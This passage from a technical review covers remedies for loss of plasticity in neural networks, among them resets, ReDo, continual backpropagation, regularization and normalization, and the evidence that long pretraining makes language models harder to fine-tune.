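| 1 | 430 | 467 | 510 | 543 |
| 4 | 409 | 565 | 585 | 617 |

AltNet's lead over periodic resets at one update per step is fairly solid, since the confidence intervals don't overlap on any of the four tasks. Its lead over the ensemble is much less certain. Their intervals overlap in six of the eight comparisons, and the paper's two sets of results disagree on a few values. (AltNet's average on a hopping task is 249 in one and 216 in the other.)

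AltNet trains two networks, but two smaller ones with the same total number of weights as a single SAC network did about as well. The method still depends on old data, since performance fell noticeably when Maheshwari and colleagues cut the replay buffer from a million transitions to 400,000. Performance also fell when they stopped the resets after 400,000 steps, so using two networks did not make the agent permanently plastic.

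AltNet also improved PPO, which has no long-term replay buffer. Over 10 million steps on the simulated ant, PPO with AltNet earned nearly twice as much reward as plain PPO, while periodic resets caused PPO's performance to collapse. The passive network learned from the active one's current data, so a well-trained network was always available. This arrangement could also let a developer keep an old system working while its successor learns.

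### Shrinking and perturbing every weight

Periodic resets replace some weights completely and leave others untouched. Shrink and Perturb, which Ash and Adams proposed for networks with a warm start, instead changes every weight slightly. In the version that Dohare and colleagues tested, each training step makes three changes:

new weight = (1 − s) × old weight − η × gradient + ε

Here s is a small constant, η is the learning rate, and ε is a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The developer sets s and the typical size of ε.

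The shrinking keeps weights from growing, so an update of a given size can still change them substantially. The noise can reactivate a dead ReLU unit by pushing its weighted sum above zero for some input, and it can separate units that have become copies of one another.

Suppose each step shrinks every weight by a fraction s = 0.0001 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001. A weight that receives no gradient loses half its value in about 6,900 steps. Eventually only accumulated noise is left, with a typical size of 0.0001 / √(2 × 0.0001), or about 0.007. Unused weights therefore drift back to small random values, while gradients keep restoring the weights that training uses.

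The method worked well on Continual ImageNet and almost eliminated the loss of plasticity on permuted MNIST, but only reduced it on CIFAR-100. The noise level is hard to choose. On permuted MNIST, too much noise made the loss of plasticity much worse, and too little had no effect. Even at a good setting, many units still died. The noise also disturbs useful weights, which is why later methods select individual units.

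### Recycling units that have gone quiet

ReDo, introduced by Sokar and colleagues, resets only dormant units. In most of their Atari experiments, it checked the network every 1,000 training steps:

1. It computes each unit's dormancy score from 64 examples.
2. It selects every unit with a score of 0.1 or less.
3. It gives those units fresh random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero.

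A reset unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't affect the network's output at first. Its random incoming weights make it respond to some inputs, so training can adjust its outgoing weights. Once these are no longer zero, training can adjust the incoming weights too. Sokar and colleagues also tried random outgoing weights, but the agents scored lower because the reset units immediately changed the output.

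With ReDo, DQN agents could make more updates per step on 17 Atari games without the collapse that plain DQN suffered. ReDo also outperformed both weight decay and periodic resets of the last layer. For the same total number of updates, an agent with ReDo scored nearly as well with a quarter of the usual experience.

In simulated robot tasks, ReDo neither raised nor lowered SAC's score, while the other two methods usually lowered it. Sokar and colleagues suspect that SAC's network was already large enough for these tasks.

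Performance collapsed when ReDo recycled random units or the most active ones instead of dormant ones. Deleting the dormant units didn't change scores, so ReDo destroys little that the agent is using.

ReDo was less successful in the ant experiment by Dohare's team. They tried 15 combinations of threshold and period, and even the best did worse than L2 regularization alone, which pulls every weight toward zero by penalizing large weights. The team call this comparison preliminary, and ReDo competes with their own method.

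With a fixed threshold, a unit that rarely responds can also be mistaken for a dead one. A unit that responds to one input in 1,000 has a 94% chance of not responding to any of the 64 examples that ReDo checks. This may not matter much in practice, since Sokar and colleagues found about the same share of dormant units with batches of 32 to 1,024 examples.

*Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2024) uses a statistical test to detect dead units. The method compares how long a unit has been inactive with the usual gaps between that unit's activations, and resets it if such a long gap would be unlikely by chance. The developer sets the threshold for how unlikely the gap must be.

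For example, a healthy unit that usually responds to one input in ten has a 0.003% chance of staying silent for 100 inputs in a row. For a unit that usually responds to one input in 1,000, the chance is 90%. After 100 silent inputs, the rule would reset the first unit and leave the second alone. It could still reset a healthy unit by mistake if the data change and the inputs that unit responds to no longer appear.

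### Continual backpropagation

ReDo checks only how active a unit is. A very active unit may still be useless if its outgoing weights are close to zero, because the next layer hardly receives its signal. Continual backpropagation, Dohare and colleagues' own method, therefore measures how much each unit contributes to the next layer. After every update, it adjusts a running score, or utility, for each unit:

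u ← 0.99 × u + 0.01 × |h| × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

Here h is the unit's current output, and w₁ to wₙ are its outgoing weights. If a unit's output stays at 2 and the absolute values of its outgoing weights sum to 0.01, its utility settles at 0.02. If another unit's output stays at 0.5 and the absolute values of its outgoing weights sum to 2, its utility settles at 1. ReDo would recycle the second unit before the first, while continual backpropagation would do the opposite.

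The method then decides whether to replace a unit:

1. Every unit's age increases by one update. Units older than a set age, the maturity threshold, are eligible for replacement.
2. The number of eligible units times the replacement rate is added to a counter for the layer.
3. Each time the counter reaches 1, the method replaces the eligible unit with the lowest utility and subtracts 1 from the counter.
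4. The replacement gets fresh random incoming weights, outgoing weights of zero, and a utility and age of zero.

With 1,000 eligible units and a replacement rate of 0.0001, the counter rises by 0.1 per update, so the method replaces one unit about every ten updates. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the last layer had 512 units and the rate was 0.00001, so the method replaced one of them about every 200 updates.

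The maturity threshold protects new units, which start with a utility of zero and would otherwise be the next to be replaced. Dohare and colleagues used thresholds of 100 updates for Continual ImageNet, 1,000 for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 for the ant.

The replacement rate and the protection period together determine how much of a layer is new at any time. In the ant experiment, the rate was 0.0001 and new units were protected for 10,000 updates. Over 10,000 updates, the method therefore replaces as many units as are eligible, and all the replacements are still protected. In the long run, about half of each 256-unit layer is less than 10,000 updates old.

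Continual backpropagation performed best of the methods Dohare's team tested on Continual ImageNet, with no decline over 5,000 tasks. On CIFAR-100, it eliminated the loss of plasticity and reached 76% accuracy with all 100 classes. Almost no units died, and the stable rank stayed high. On permuted MNIST, it did better than a network that started fresh on every task, because it could reuse some of what it had learned. It also worked there over a wide range of replacement rates.

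An agent controlling a simulated ant robot, trained with continual backpropagation and slight L2 regularization, kept improving for all 50 million steps under constant friction, while standard PPO collapsed. When the friction changed, the agent lost little or no plasticity. The combination also prevented the decline with two other simulated robots.

These results depend on the L2 regularization. Without it, performance in reinforcement learning was so sensitive to the settings that the researchers reported only results that included it. Even with it, performance was very sensitive to the replacement rate, though not to the maturity threshold or the strength of the regularization. This sensitivity is a serious drawback for a large system, because a developer can't repeat a long training run many times to find the right rate.

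In all of these experiments, continual backpropagation ran from the start of training. The results therefore show that it can prevent loss of plasticity, but not that turning it on later would restore plasticity in a network that has already lost it.

### Does gradient descent need a random component?

Dohare and colleagues conclude that continual learning needs a random component, in addition to gradient descent, to keep units varied. Some of their results support this. The standard CIFAR-100 network used L2 regularization, at the best of three strengths they tried, yet it fell 5% behind a fresh network. On permuted MNIST, L2 regularization reduced the loss of plasticity, but the number of dead units kept rising. Shrink and Perturb, which also shrinks the weights but adds noise, almost eliminated the loss. This is the most direct evidence, because the noise is the main difference between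 the two methods.

Their other results show that the claim is too general. On Continual ImageNet, a network with L2 regularization and no added noise kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks, and the researchers list L2 regularization among the methods that keep plasticity there "apparently indefinitely". L2 regularization involves no randomness, only a penalty that gradient descent can minimize. On the ant, Shrink and Perturb was not markedly better than L2 regularization alone, so the noise added little.

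On the ant robot, L2 regularization prevented a decline only at a strength of 0.001, ten times the strength used with continual backpropagation, and the agent then got stuck with a mediocre policy. Weaker regularization allowed a large decline. On one of the other robots, performance still fell somewhat with L2 regularization. An agent that never learns a very good policy has less performance to lose, so steady performance at a low level is weak evidence of plasticity.

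Continual backpropagation adds randomness, but it also removes dead units and keeps weights small, and either of those effects could account for much of its benefit. Using DrQ, Nikishin and colleagues tested whether resets need new randomness. They reset layers to their initial weights instead of drawing new random ones. The agent performed almost identically, so it didn't need new randomness at each reset. The initial weights were still random, which probably mattered because units that all start with the same weights would remain copies of one another.

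Randomness alone doesn't preserve plasticity. Dropout is random, but at a typical setting it worsened the loss of plasticity on permuted MNIST. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that a network needs units that differ from one another and can still change. Random weights are an easy way to get such units, and strong enough L2 regularization can sometimes preserve them. A direct test would be to run continual backpropagation but reset each replaced unit to its own original weights. If that worked as well as drawing new random weights, the network would need its initial variety but not new randomness.

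### What a reset destroys

A complete reset erases every ability stored in the weights, and the network can regain them only by training again. Dohare and colleagues consider complete resets practical in reinforcement learning only for agents with a large buffer of past data. An agent that keeps little or none would return to its starting point, as PPO did when it was reset periodically. The training data may also be unavailable because the developer deleted them, or because another company trained the network and released only its weights.

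Nikishin and colleagues describe an alternative from Igl and colleagues, who in 2021 trained a fresh network to imitate the old one and then replaced the old one with it. This doesn't require a store of past experience, but the new network learns the old one's behaviour, which may need to change if the developer wants a different objective.

Even a full replay buffer may not be enough for retargeting, because its stored rewards come from the old objective. The developer can recalculate them if the new reward is a formula based on the stored states and actions, but if it depends on people's judgements of an assistant's answers, people have to judge the stored answers again. The buffer may also contain few examples of the behaviour that the new objective rewards, since the old agent had no reason to produce it.

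Resetting individual units destroys less of what the network has learned, but the methods use current data to judge which units are useful. In continual backpropagation, a unit that stops activating loses 99% of its utility score in about 460 updates. If a developer retrains an assistant on a narrow set of conversations that never involve arithmetic, units used mainly for arithmetic would soon look useless, and the method could replace them even though the assistant will need them later. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address forgetting, and suggest a longer-term measure of utility. Mixing old examples into the new training would also keep such units in use, if the developer still has them.

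## Preventing the loss through weight control, normalization and activation functions

Resets repair a network by replacing some of its weights. A developer can instead try to keep the damage from building up, by limiting how far the weights drift, rescaling the signals between layers or choosing units that can't become inactive. These methods act throughout training and never erase a unit all at once. But a constant pull on the weights can still gradually weaken abilities that the current data don't exercise.

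### Pulling weights toward zero or toward their starting values

L2 regularization adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss:

loss + λ × (θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ²)

Here θ₁ to θₙ are the network's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weight decay, which language model developers commonly use in pretraining, has nearly the same effect.

Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, changed one thing. Their penalty measures each weight's distance from its initial value, a₁ to aₙ, instead of from zero:

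loss + λ × ((θ₁ − a₁)² + (θ₂ − a₂)² + … + (θₙ − aₙ)²)

Suppose a weight started at 0.3, has grown to 2.0 and no longer affects the loss. L2 regularization gradually moves it to 0, while the regenerative penalty moves it back to 0.3. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.01 and a λ of 0.01, each step under either penalty removes 0.02% of the remaining distance, so the weight covers half the distance in about 3,500 steps.

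L2 regularization limits weight growth, but it pulls unused weights toward zero. A unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are both close to zero barely learns, because the correction to each set is proportional to the size of the other. Pulling all weights toward zero can also leave a layer with fewer distinct directions of activity. The regenerative penalty limits the size of the weights too, but preserves the variety of their random starting values.

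Kumar and colleagues compared L2 regularization with the regenerative penalty on five sequences of image tasks. They used small networks, chose the best settings for each method, and ran ten new trials with them. L2 regularization worked well on permuted MNIST and Continual ImageNet, but it lost much more plasticity than the regenerative penalty on two sequences with random labels and on one that alternated between five classes and a single class. The regenerative penalty was among the three best methods on all five sequences, and networks trained with it had a higher stable rank than those trained with L2 regularization.

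The random-label results matter most for retargeting, although the network can only memorize such labels.

The researchers also tried drawing new random target values at every step instead of using the fixed initial ones. Random values centred on zero average out to zero, so the typical pull is the same as in L2 regularization, with noise added. This makes the variant similar to Shrink and Perturb. In these tests, the constant supply of new randomness worked much worse than returning to the original random values.

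Small weights weren't necessary for good results. Continual backpropagation and one of the alternative activation functions did well in several tests despite surprisingly large average weights.

A developer who applies this penalty to a pretrained model has to decide which weights count as initial. Pulling the weights toward their random values from before pretraining would slowly erase abilities that the new data don't use. The pretrained values would be a safer target for those abilities, but if pretraining had already reduced the model's plasticity, the penalty would keep the model near that less plastic state. Kumar and colleagues tested neither option and did not study forgetting.

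### Limiting only the weights that have grown too large

Weight clipping changes only the weights that leave a fixed range, whereas both penalties pull on every weight. If the limit is 0.5, clipping resets a weight of 0.9 to 0.5 and leaves a weight of 0.2 unchanged. Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, report that clipping improved generalization, reduced loss of plasticity and made high replay ratios easier to use. Its main attraction is that developers can add it to an existing system without changing the optimizer or architecture. Clipping does not directly revive a dead unit whose weights are already inside the range.

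A layer's weights can also combine to stretch some inputs too much, even when no single weight is large. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the weights can stretch any input. *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization* (2024) proposes a penalty that pulls this norm toward one. If a layer stretches inputs fourfold in one direction and halves them in another, L2 regularization shrinks both factors in proportion, while the spectral penalty reduces only the fourfold stretch. The layer therefore keeps the signal it still passes on in the weaker direction.

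The target is one because a strong pull toward zero can cause the same kind of collapse as L2 regularization. The method also applies to the bias terms (constants that a unit adds to its sum) and the parameters inside normalization layers, because those grow during training too.

Parseval regularization targets duplicated units. *Plasticine* gives its penalty for a weight matrix W as

λ × ‖W Wᵀ − s I‖

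where I is the identity matrix, s is a scaling constant, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of W Wᵀ compares the incoming weights of two units. With s = 1, two units with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) incur no penalty. If both have (1, 0), the expression inside the bars has a size of about 1.41, and training pushes the copies apart.

### The dispute over normalization

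Dohare and colleagues found that Adam, dropout and normalization, three of the most widely used tools in deep learning, made loss of plasticity worse on permuted MNIST. With Adam, the share of dead units rose early and levelled off at around 60%. Dropout lowered performance at a typical probability of 0.1 and made almost no difference at 0.03. Normalization improved accuracy on the early tasks but reduced it on the later ones, when the network also had more dead units than one without normalization.

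Lyle and colleagues judged layer normalization much more favourably. For each example, this method takes the weighted sums of a layer's units, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The researchers showed that this can allow dead ReLU units to become active again.

If a layer's three sums are 2, 1 and −4, normalization turns them into about 0.89, 0.51 and −1.40, so the third unit outputs 0. If its sum rises to −3, it still outputs 0, but the mean and standard deviation change, so the other two normalized values become about 0.93 and 0.46. The third unit's weights therefore affect the loss through the other two units, and backpropagation makes a small correction to them. This works only if normalization comes before the activation function.

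Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement:

- Dohare's team used an online form of batch normalization, which relies on statistics gathered from earlier images. After a change of task, those statistics probably describe the wrong data. Layer normalization uses only the current example.
- The correction that reaches a dead unit through layer normalization is tiny. Adam enlarges small gradients, so the unit may still move. Dohare's team trained their normalized network with plain gradient descent.
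- They used the learning rate that suited the network without normalization, which may not have suited the normalized one.
- Their normalized network had no separate control on weight growth, which lowers the effective learning rate under normalization.

Weight growth fits the pattern of an early gain and a later loss, but I doubt that it is the whole explanation. The CIFAR-100 network fell 5% behind a fresh one despite having both batch normalization and L2 regularization. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, layer normalization with Adam prevented only some of the loss across their five sequences. The clearest test would be to train the same network on Dohare's 800 tasks with each type of normalization, with and without fixed weight size, and tune the learning rate for each version.

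*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* supports combining remedies. Layer normalization alone reduced the damage from large targets but did not remove it. Combining it with weight decay was highly effective on a range of artificial tasks and also helped Atari agents.

### Normalizing and fixing the size of the weights

Lyle and colleagues built the combination into a method called Normalize-and-Project. The developer puts layer normalization before every activation function, and at intervals during training rescales each layer's weights to their original length:

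W ← ρ × W / ‖W‖

Here ρ is the initial length of the layer's weights. The rescaling doesn't need to happen often. Atari agents did almost as well with rescaling every 1,000 steps as with rescaling every step.

The researchers trained networks on random image labels that they replaced 200 times, and added the method to several existing remedies, including L2 regularization, regenerative regularization and Shrink and Perturb. Nearly all the remedies improved, and the differences between them shrank. ReDo did not improve, possibly because its designers built it for networks without normalization.

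They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in sequence, for 20 million frames each, then repeated the cycle. On the second visit, the agent with Normalize-and-Project learned about as well as a newly initialized one, while the standard agent did poorly. The researchers reset the optimizer and restarted the learning rate schedule at each change of game, so the result applies when the developer knows the task is changing, as anyone retargeting a system would.

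The method did little harm to ordinary training. A 400-million-parameter language model predicted 45.7% of tokens correctly with it and 44.8% without it, and image classifiers scored almost the same either way. These tests did not measure whether the method makes a language model easier to retrain.

Keeping the size of the weights constant also stops the effective learning rate from falling, and agents often need that fall on single Atari games. Gradually lowering the learning rate itself, from 0.0000625 to 0.000001, made up for this, and the method with this schedule did best of the four versions tested over 57 games. The developer now has to choose the schedule, but can also raise the rate again when the objective changes.

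### Activation functions that keep a signal flowing

Developers can also avoid dead units by choosing a different activation function. Concatenated ReLU, or CReLU, gives each unit two outputs:

CReLU(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x))

Concatenated ReLU gives each unit two outputs, so a sum of −3 produces 0 and 3, and a sum of 3 produces 3 and 0. One output is active for any sum except exactly 0, which lets corrections pass through. The next layer receives twice as many inputs and needs twice as many weights, unless the developer makes the layers narrower.

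Deep Fourier features use sin(x) and cos(x) in the same way. The slopes of these functions are cos(x) and −sin(x), and their squares always add up to 1. At least one slope therefore has a size of about 0.71 or more, however large x gets.

An activation function that keeps the signal flowing doesn't guarantee that the network stays plastic. In Kumar's tests, networks with CReLU did well on four of the five sequences but lost their plasticity completely on the one that alternated between five classes and a single class, where their weights had grown very large. In Dohare's test with slowly drifting inputs, networks with ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, lost less plasticity than those with ReLU or tanh, but still a notable amount. These functions address one cause of plasticity loss, so a network that uses them still needs some control on its weights.

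### Resetting the optimizer's state

Resetting Adam's running averages when the task changes prevents the oversized updates that can otherwise follow. Adam's bias correction compensates for the averages starting at zero, so the first update after a reset has the normal size regardless of the gradient's scale.

Resetting the optimizer requires almost no computation and destroys none of the network's abilities, but it can't repair weights. Kumar and colleagues note that in earlier work by Lyle's team, resetting the optimizer whenever an agent's targets changed did not by itself prevent loss of plasticity.

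A developer who doesn't know when the data will change can instead make Adam's two averages adapt at the same speed. Dohare's team used this partial remedy on the simulated ant, and it made the largest weight changes substantially smaller.

### Which remedies worked in on-policy reinforcement learning

Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers or on agents with large replay buffers. Juliani and Ash tested them on PPO. Their main task was a small maze in which an agent collects blue jewels and avoids red ones. Training ran for ten rounds, with 100 mazes available in the first, and the mazes changed between rounds in one of three ways:

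- the researchers shuffled the agent's observations
- 100 new mazes replaced the old ones
- 100 new mazes joined the old ones

They compared each method with an agent that simply carried on training and with one that they reset completely before every round. The agent that carried on lost plasticity even when the new mazes came from the same distribution as the old ones.

| Method | Result on the mazes |
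|---|---|
| Plasticity injection | Worse than doing nothing under all three changes |
| Resetting the last layer | Failed under all three |
| CReLU | Worked with new mazes, failed with shuffled observations |
| ReDo | Some benefit, but worse than doing nothing when mazes accumulated |
| Layer normalization | Fixed performance on training mazes, but did worse than doing nothing on unseen mazes with shuffled observations |
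| L2 and regenerative regularization, Shrink and Perturb | Reduced the loss under all three |

Plasticity injection freezes the network's last layer, adds the output of a new trainable layer, and subtracts the output of a frozen copy of the new layer. The two new outputs cancel at first, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change until training adjusts the trainable layer.

Juliani and Ash call the successful methods "regenerative" because they all push weights back toward their initial distribution. The best overall combined layer normalization with a version of Shrink and Perturb applied after every gradient step. Results on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, were largely the same. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with either this continuous Shrink and Perturb or regenerative regularization earned more reward than the standard agent over 20 runs, but the researchers lacked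 the resources to test the other methods there.

This comparison is the best evidence here for choosing among remedies, because one team ran them all on the same tasks and tested them on unseen mazes as well as the training ones. However, the researchers tuned each method only on the shuffled observations, with five runs per setting, and the best strength for regenerative regularization was 100 times larger on CoinRun than on the mazes. Ten rounds may also be too few to expose slow damage like that seen in the simulated ant.

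The benchmark *Plasticine* (2025) makes such comparisons easier to repeat. It implements more than 13 remedies and six measurements in shared code, with both PPO and an agent that learns values from a replay buffer. Its tasks range from single Atari games to a simulated dog that must learn to stand, walk, run and trot in turn. The paper shows example learning curves for individual environments but does not rank the remedies overall.

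In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured how loss of plasticity in PPO agents is affected by the width of the bell curve from which the agents draw each action. They use their findings to suggest why common remedies work, and they also tested policies on a real robotic arm.

When a PPO agent draws its actions from a bell curve, the gradient for the curve's centre typically grows in proportion to 1/σ, where σ is the curve's width. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 makes that gradient about ten times larger, which is one possible link between less varied actions and loss of plasticity. A remedy that keeps actions varied could therefore appear to repair the network when it has only limited this growth. Anyone comparing remedies in PPO should record σ as well as the reward.

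### Matching remedies to symptoms

| Symptom | Remedy | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights keep growing | L2 regularization | Tuning; may make units alike or hold back the policy | Mixed: good on some image tasks and in the mazes, poor on random labels |
| Weights grow and units become alike | Regenerative regularization | Tuning; storing the initial weights | Fairly strong for small networks: Kumar and colleagues and Juliani and Ash agree |
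| A few weights become very large | Weight clipping | Choosing the limit | Limited: one team's experiments |
| A layer stretches some directions too much | Spectral regularization | Estimating the spectral norm during training | Limited: one team's experiments |
| Weights grow under normalization | Rescaling them to their original length | Choosing a learning rate schedule | Fairly strong: rescaling alone preserved learning on random labels |
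| Units die | Layer normalization before the activation function, or CReLU | Controlling weight growth; CReLU needs more weights or narrower layers | Mixed: results depend on the task, and generalization can suffer |
| Updates are too large after a change of objective | Resetting the optimizer | Knowing when the change happens | Strong for this symptom, weak as a complete remedy |

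## Does longer pretraining make language models harder to fine-tune?

Researchers developed most of the remedies so far on small networks that they could train many times. Language model developers usually pretrain once, on as much text as the budget allows, and then fine-tune the result. More pretraining lowers a model's loss, so developers expect it to improve the fine-tuned model too, but since 2024 several teams have found exceptions. Some long-pretrained models lose more of their old abilities during fine-tuning, and some become slightly worse at learning new material. Both problems make a model harder to retarget, but they seem to have different causes.

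### Catastrophic overtraining

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights whose developers had released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned a series of these checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant, to improve their instruction following. They tried several learning rates for each checkpoint, kept the one that gave the best instruction following, and averaged three runs.

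Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints improved with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the one pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall it did about as well as a checkpoint pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining brought no lasting benefit. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

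The damage depended on the new task. When the researchers fine-tuned the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, the longest-pretrained ones still did best. But they lost more of their other abilities, and afterward did worse on a test of everyday physical reasoning than checkpoints with less pretraining.

The effect did not appear in a model with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This is only weak evidence that larger models avoid it, because that model saw at most about 430 tokens per weight, while OLMo-1B had seen about 2,500 per weight when its results began to fall.

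### Why the same change does more damage

The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from a single training run, during which the developers lowered the learning rate. Later checkpoints had therefore seen more text and trained at a lower rate, and either difference could explain the result. To separate them, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Each run had its own schedule that lowered the learning rate to zero, so all the finished models ended at the same rate.

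The researchers then added random noise of a fixed size to each model's weights and measured its perplexity on web text before and after. A perplexity of 20 means that the next token is as uncertain as a fair draw among 20 tokens. The more tokens a model had trained on, the more the same noise raised its perplexity. Up to a point, the improvement from longer pretraining outweighed this extra rise. Beyond that point, the noisy model got worse with more pretraining, and with larger noise this point came earlier. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also raised perplexity on web text more in models that had been pretrained longer.

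*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* gives an approximate formula for the damage:

increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

Fine-tuning raises the pretraining loss by about ½κ‖Δ‖², where ‖Δ‖ is the distance it moves the weights and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction. If ‖Δ‖² is 4 and κ is 0.1, the loss rises by 0.2. If longer pretraining has tripled κ, the same movement raises the loss by 0.6. The formula holds only for small movements.

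Springer and colleagues also proved that the effect occurs in a simple linear network, which learns the features of its task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the loss, but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise, which adds about 2dγ²σ, where d is the network's width and γ is the typical size of the noise. Learning a feature therefore helps the noisy network only if σ is greater than 2dγ². With a width of 100 and noise of 0.05, this threshold is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 removes 4 from the loss and adds 1, while a feature of strength 0.1 removes 0.01 and adds 0.05. Long pretraining eventually reaches features below the threshold.

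The long-pretrained models in these experiments were fragile but could still change. With the learning rate that best suited each new task, very long pretraining made the small models worse at the new task on two of six datasets and worse at predicting web text on four. A lower learning rate can limit the damage, but it may leave the model worse at the new task.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues nevertheless count catastrophic overtraining as a form of plasticity loss, but Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, describe overtrained models as more plastic, since they learn new features readily and forget old ones. By the definitions used here, most of what Springer and colleagues measured is forgetting. It still adds to the retargeting cost, which includes the abilities a model loses in the process.

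### The dispute over the learning rate

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reports similar fragility in models with 20 to 150 million weights, but three of its researchers had also worked on the original study. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning results more sensitive to small disturbances, in the language model MultiBERT and in OLMo checkpoints that learned mathematics problems. The effect seems to be real in small models, so the main disagreement is about its cause.

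Rofin and colleagues attribute the difficulty of fine-tuning mainly to developers lowering the learning rate during pretraining. In simpler networks, the curvature of the loss tends to rise to about 2 divided by the learning rate and stay there. Gradient descent starts to overshoot at that limit. Lowering the learning rate raises the limit, so the curvature can grow again.

The researchers estimated the sharpness of five language models, meaning how steeply the loss rises around their weights, by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the models' predictions changed. Sharpness rose during pretraining. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3, trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run before their developers lowered it. Their sharpness stayed flat until the learning rate began to fall, then rose steeply. SmolLM3 also began to forget much more during fine-tuning at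 exactly that point. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

The learning rate during fine-tuning also matters. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each at several rates, and compared the resulting versions once they fitted the new data equally well. The versions trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities. Doubling the rate doubles how far a step shifts the model's internal activity, but less than doubles how much the step lowers the loss. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 10 units and shifts the activity by 1 degree, while a step twice as large lowers the loss by 15 units and shifts the activity by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 30 units then shifts the activity by 3 degrees with small steps and 4 with large ones. The researchers recommend the lowest rate that still gives good performance on the new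 task.

Their explanation may still be compatible with the controlled test by Springer and colleagues, in which the longer-trained models were more fragile even though every model finished at a learning rate of zero. The longer runs trained on more tokens at low rates, which could account for some of the fragility. The learning rate followed a cosine curve, which stays below a tenth of its peak for about the last fifth of a run. That is about 0.8 billion tokens in the shortest run and 26 billion in the longest.

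Experiments that changed the learning-rate schedule directly give better evidence that it matters. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* trained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens and varied how long the learning rate was lowered. Lowering it over the last 20% of training gave the best pretraining loss, but lowering it over the last 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the best balance between learning and forgetting. Higher peak learning rates also helped.

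Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, never lowered the rate. They compared this with six schedules that did, and tuned the fine-tuning rate for every model. The table shows how the constant rate did against the best of the other schedules on each measure:

| Model size | Pretraining loss | Benchmarks before fine-tuning | Benchmarks after fine-tuning |
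|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.071 higher | 1.7 points lower | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion weights | 0.127 higher | 0.8 points lower | 1.1 points higher |

The models pretrained at a constant learning rate started out worse but ended up better, though the smaller model's gain is small enough that chance could explain it. The comparison also doesn't show whether a constant rate prevents overtraining, since testing that would require fine-tuning checkpoints from different stages of the same run.

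### Reducing the damage

A developer can also make a model less fragile late in pretraining. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours regions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly, but it roughly doubles the computation needed for training because each step requires two gradients.

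In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, pretrained models with 60 million weights learned to write code. At the same loss on the new task, models pretrained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) forgot 80% less than models pretrained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. SAM also reduced forgetting when the researchers compared models with equal pretraining loss, so its benefit wasn't just the effect of a shorter pretraining run.

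The researchers then trained OLMo-2-1B, which had already been pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, on another 50 billion with SAM. After fine-tuning on mathematics questions, it had forgotten 31% less than a copy given the same extra training with the standard method. The extra tokens were about 1% of the original pretraining, so developers may be able to make an existing model less fragile with little extra compute, provided they have suitable general text to train it on.

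Another option is to change how fine-tuning begins. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, again used OLMo-1B checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning reproduced the decline, which is a useful replication by a separate team. They then mixed the old and new losses:

(1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss

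When α, the weight on the new loss, rose steadily from 0 to 1 at the start of fine-tuning and stayed at 1 afterward, later checkpoints did as well as earlier ones or better. On one of the two instruction datasets, the last checkpoint, which should have been the most overtrained, gave the best result. Mixing in a fixed share of pretraining text throughout fine-tuning also reduced the damage.

These results suggest that the sudden switch to a new loss causes much of the harm, which fits Liu and Mou's finding that changing tasks gradually preserves plasticity in small networks. Both methods need pretraining text and some extra computation. A developer replacing an unwanted reward would also have to choose which old loss to keep, since keeping the pretraining loss protects general abilities but keeping the old reward would reinforce the unwanted behaviour.

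### Learning a new language after long pretraining

While the overtraining experiments mainly measure what fine-tuning destroys, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the Vietnamese probes described earlier to measure how well a model still learns. They trained eight models, with 5 to 314 million weights, for up to 48 cycles through eight languages, or 1.9 trillion tokens.

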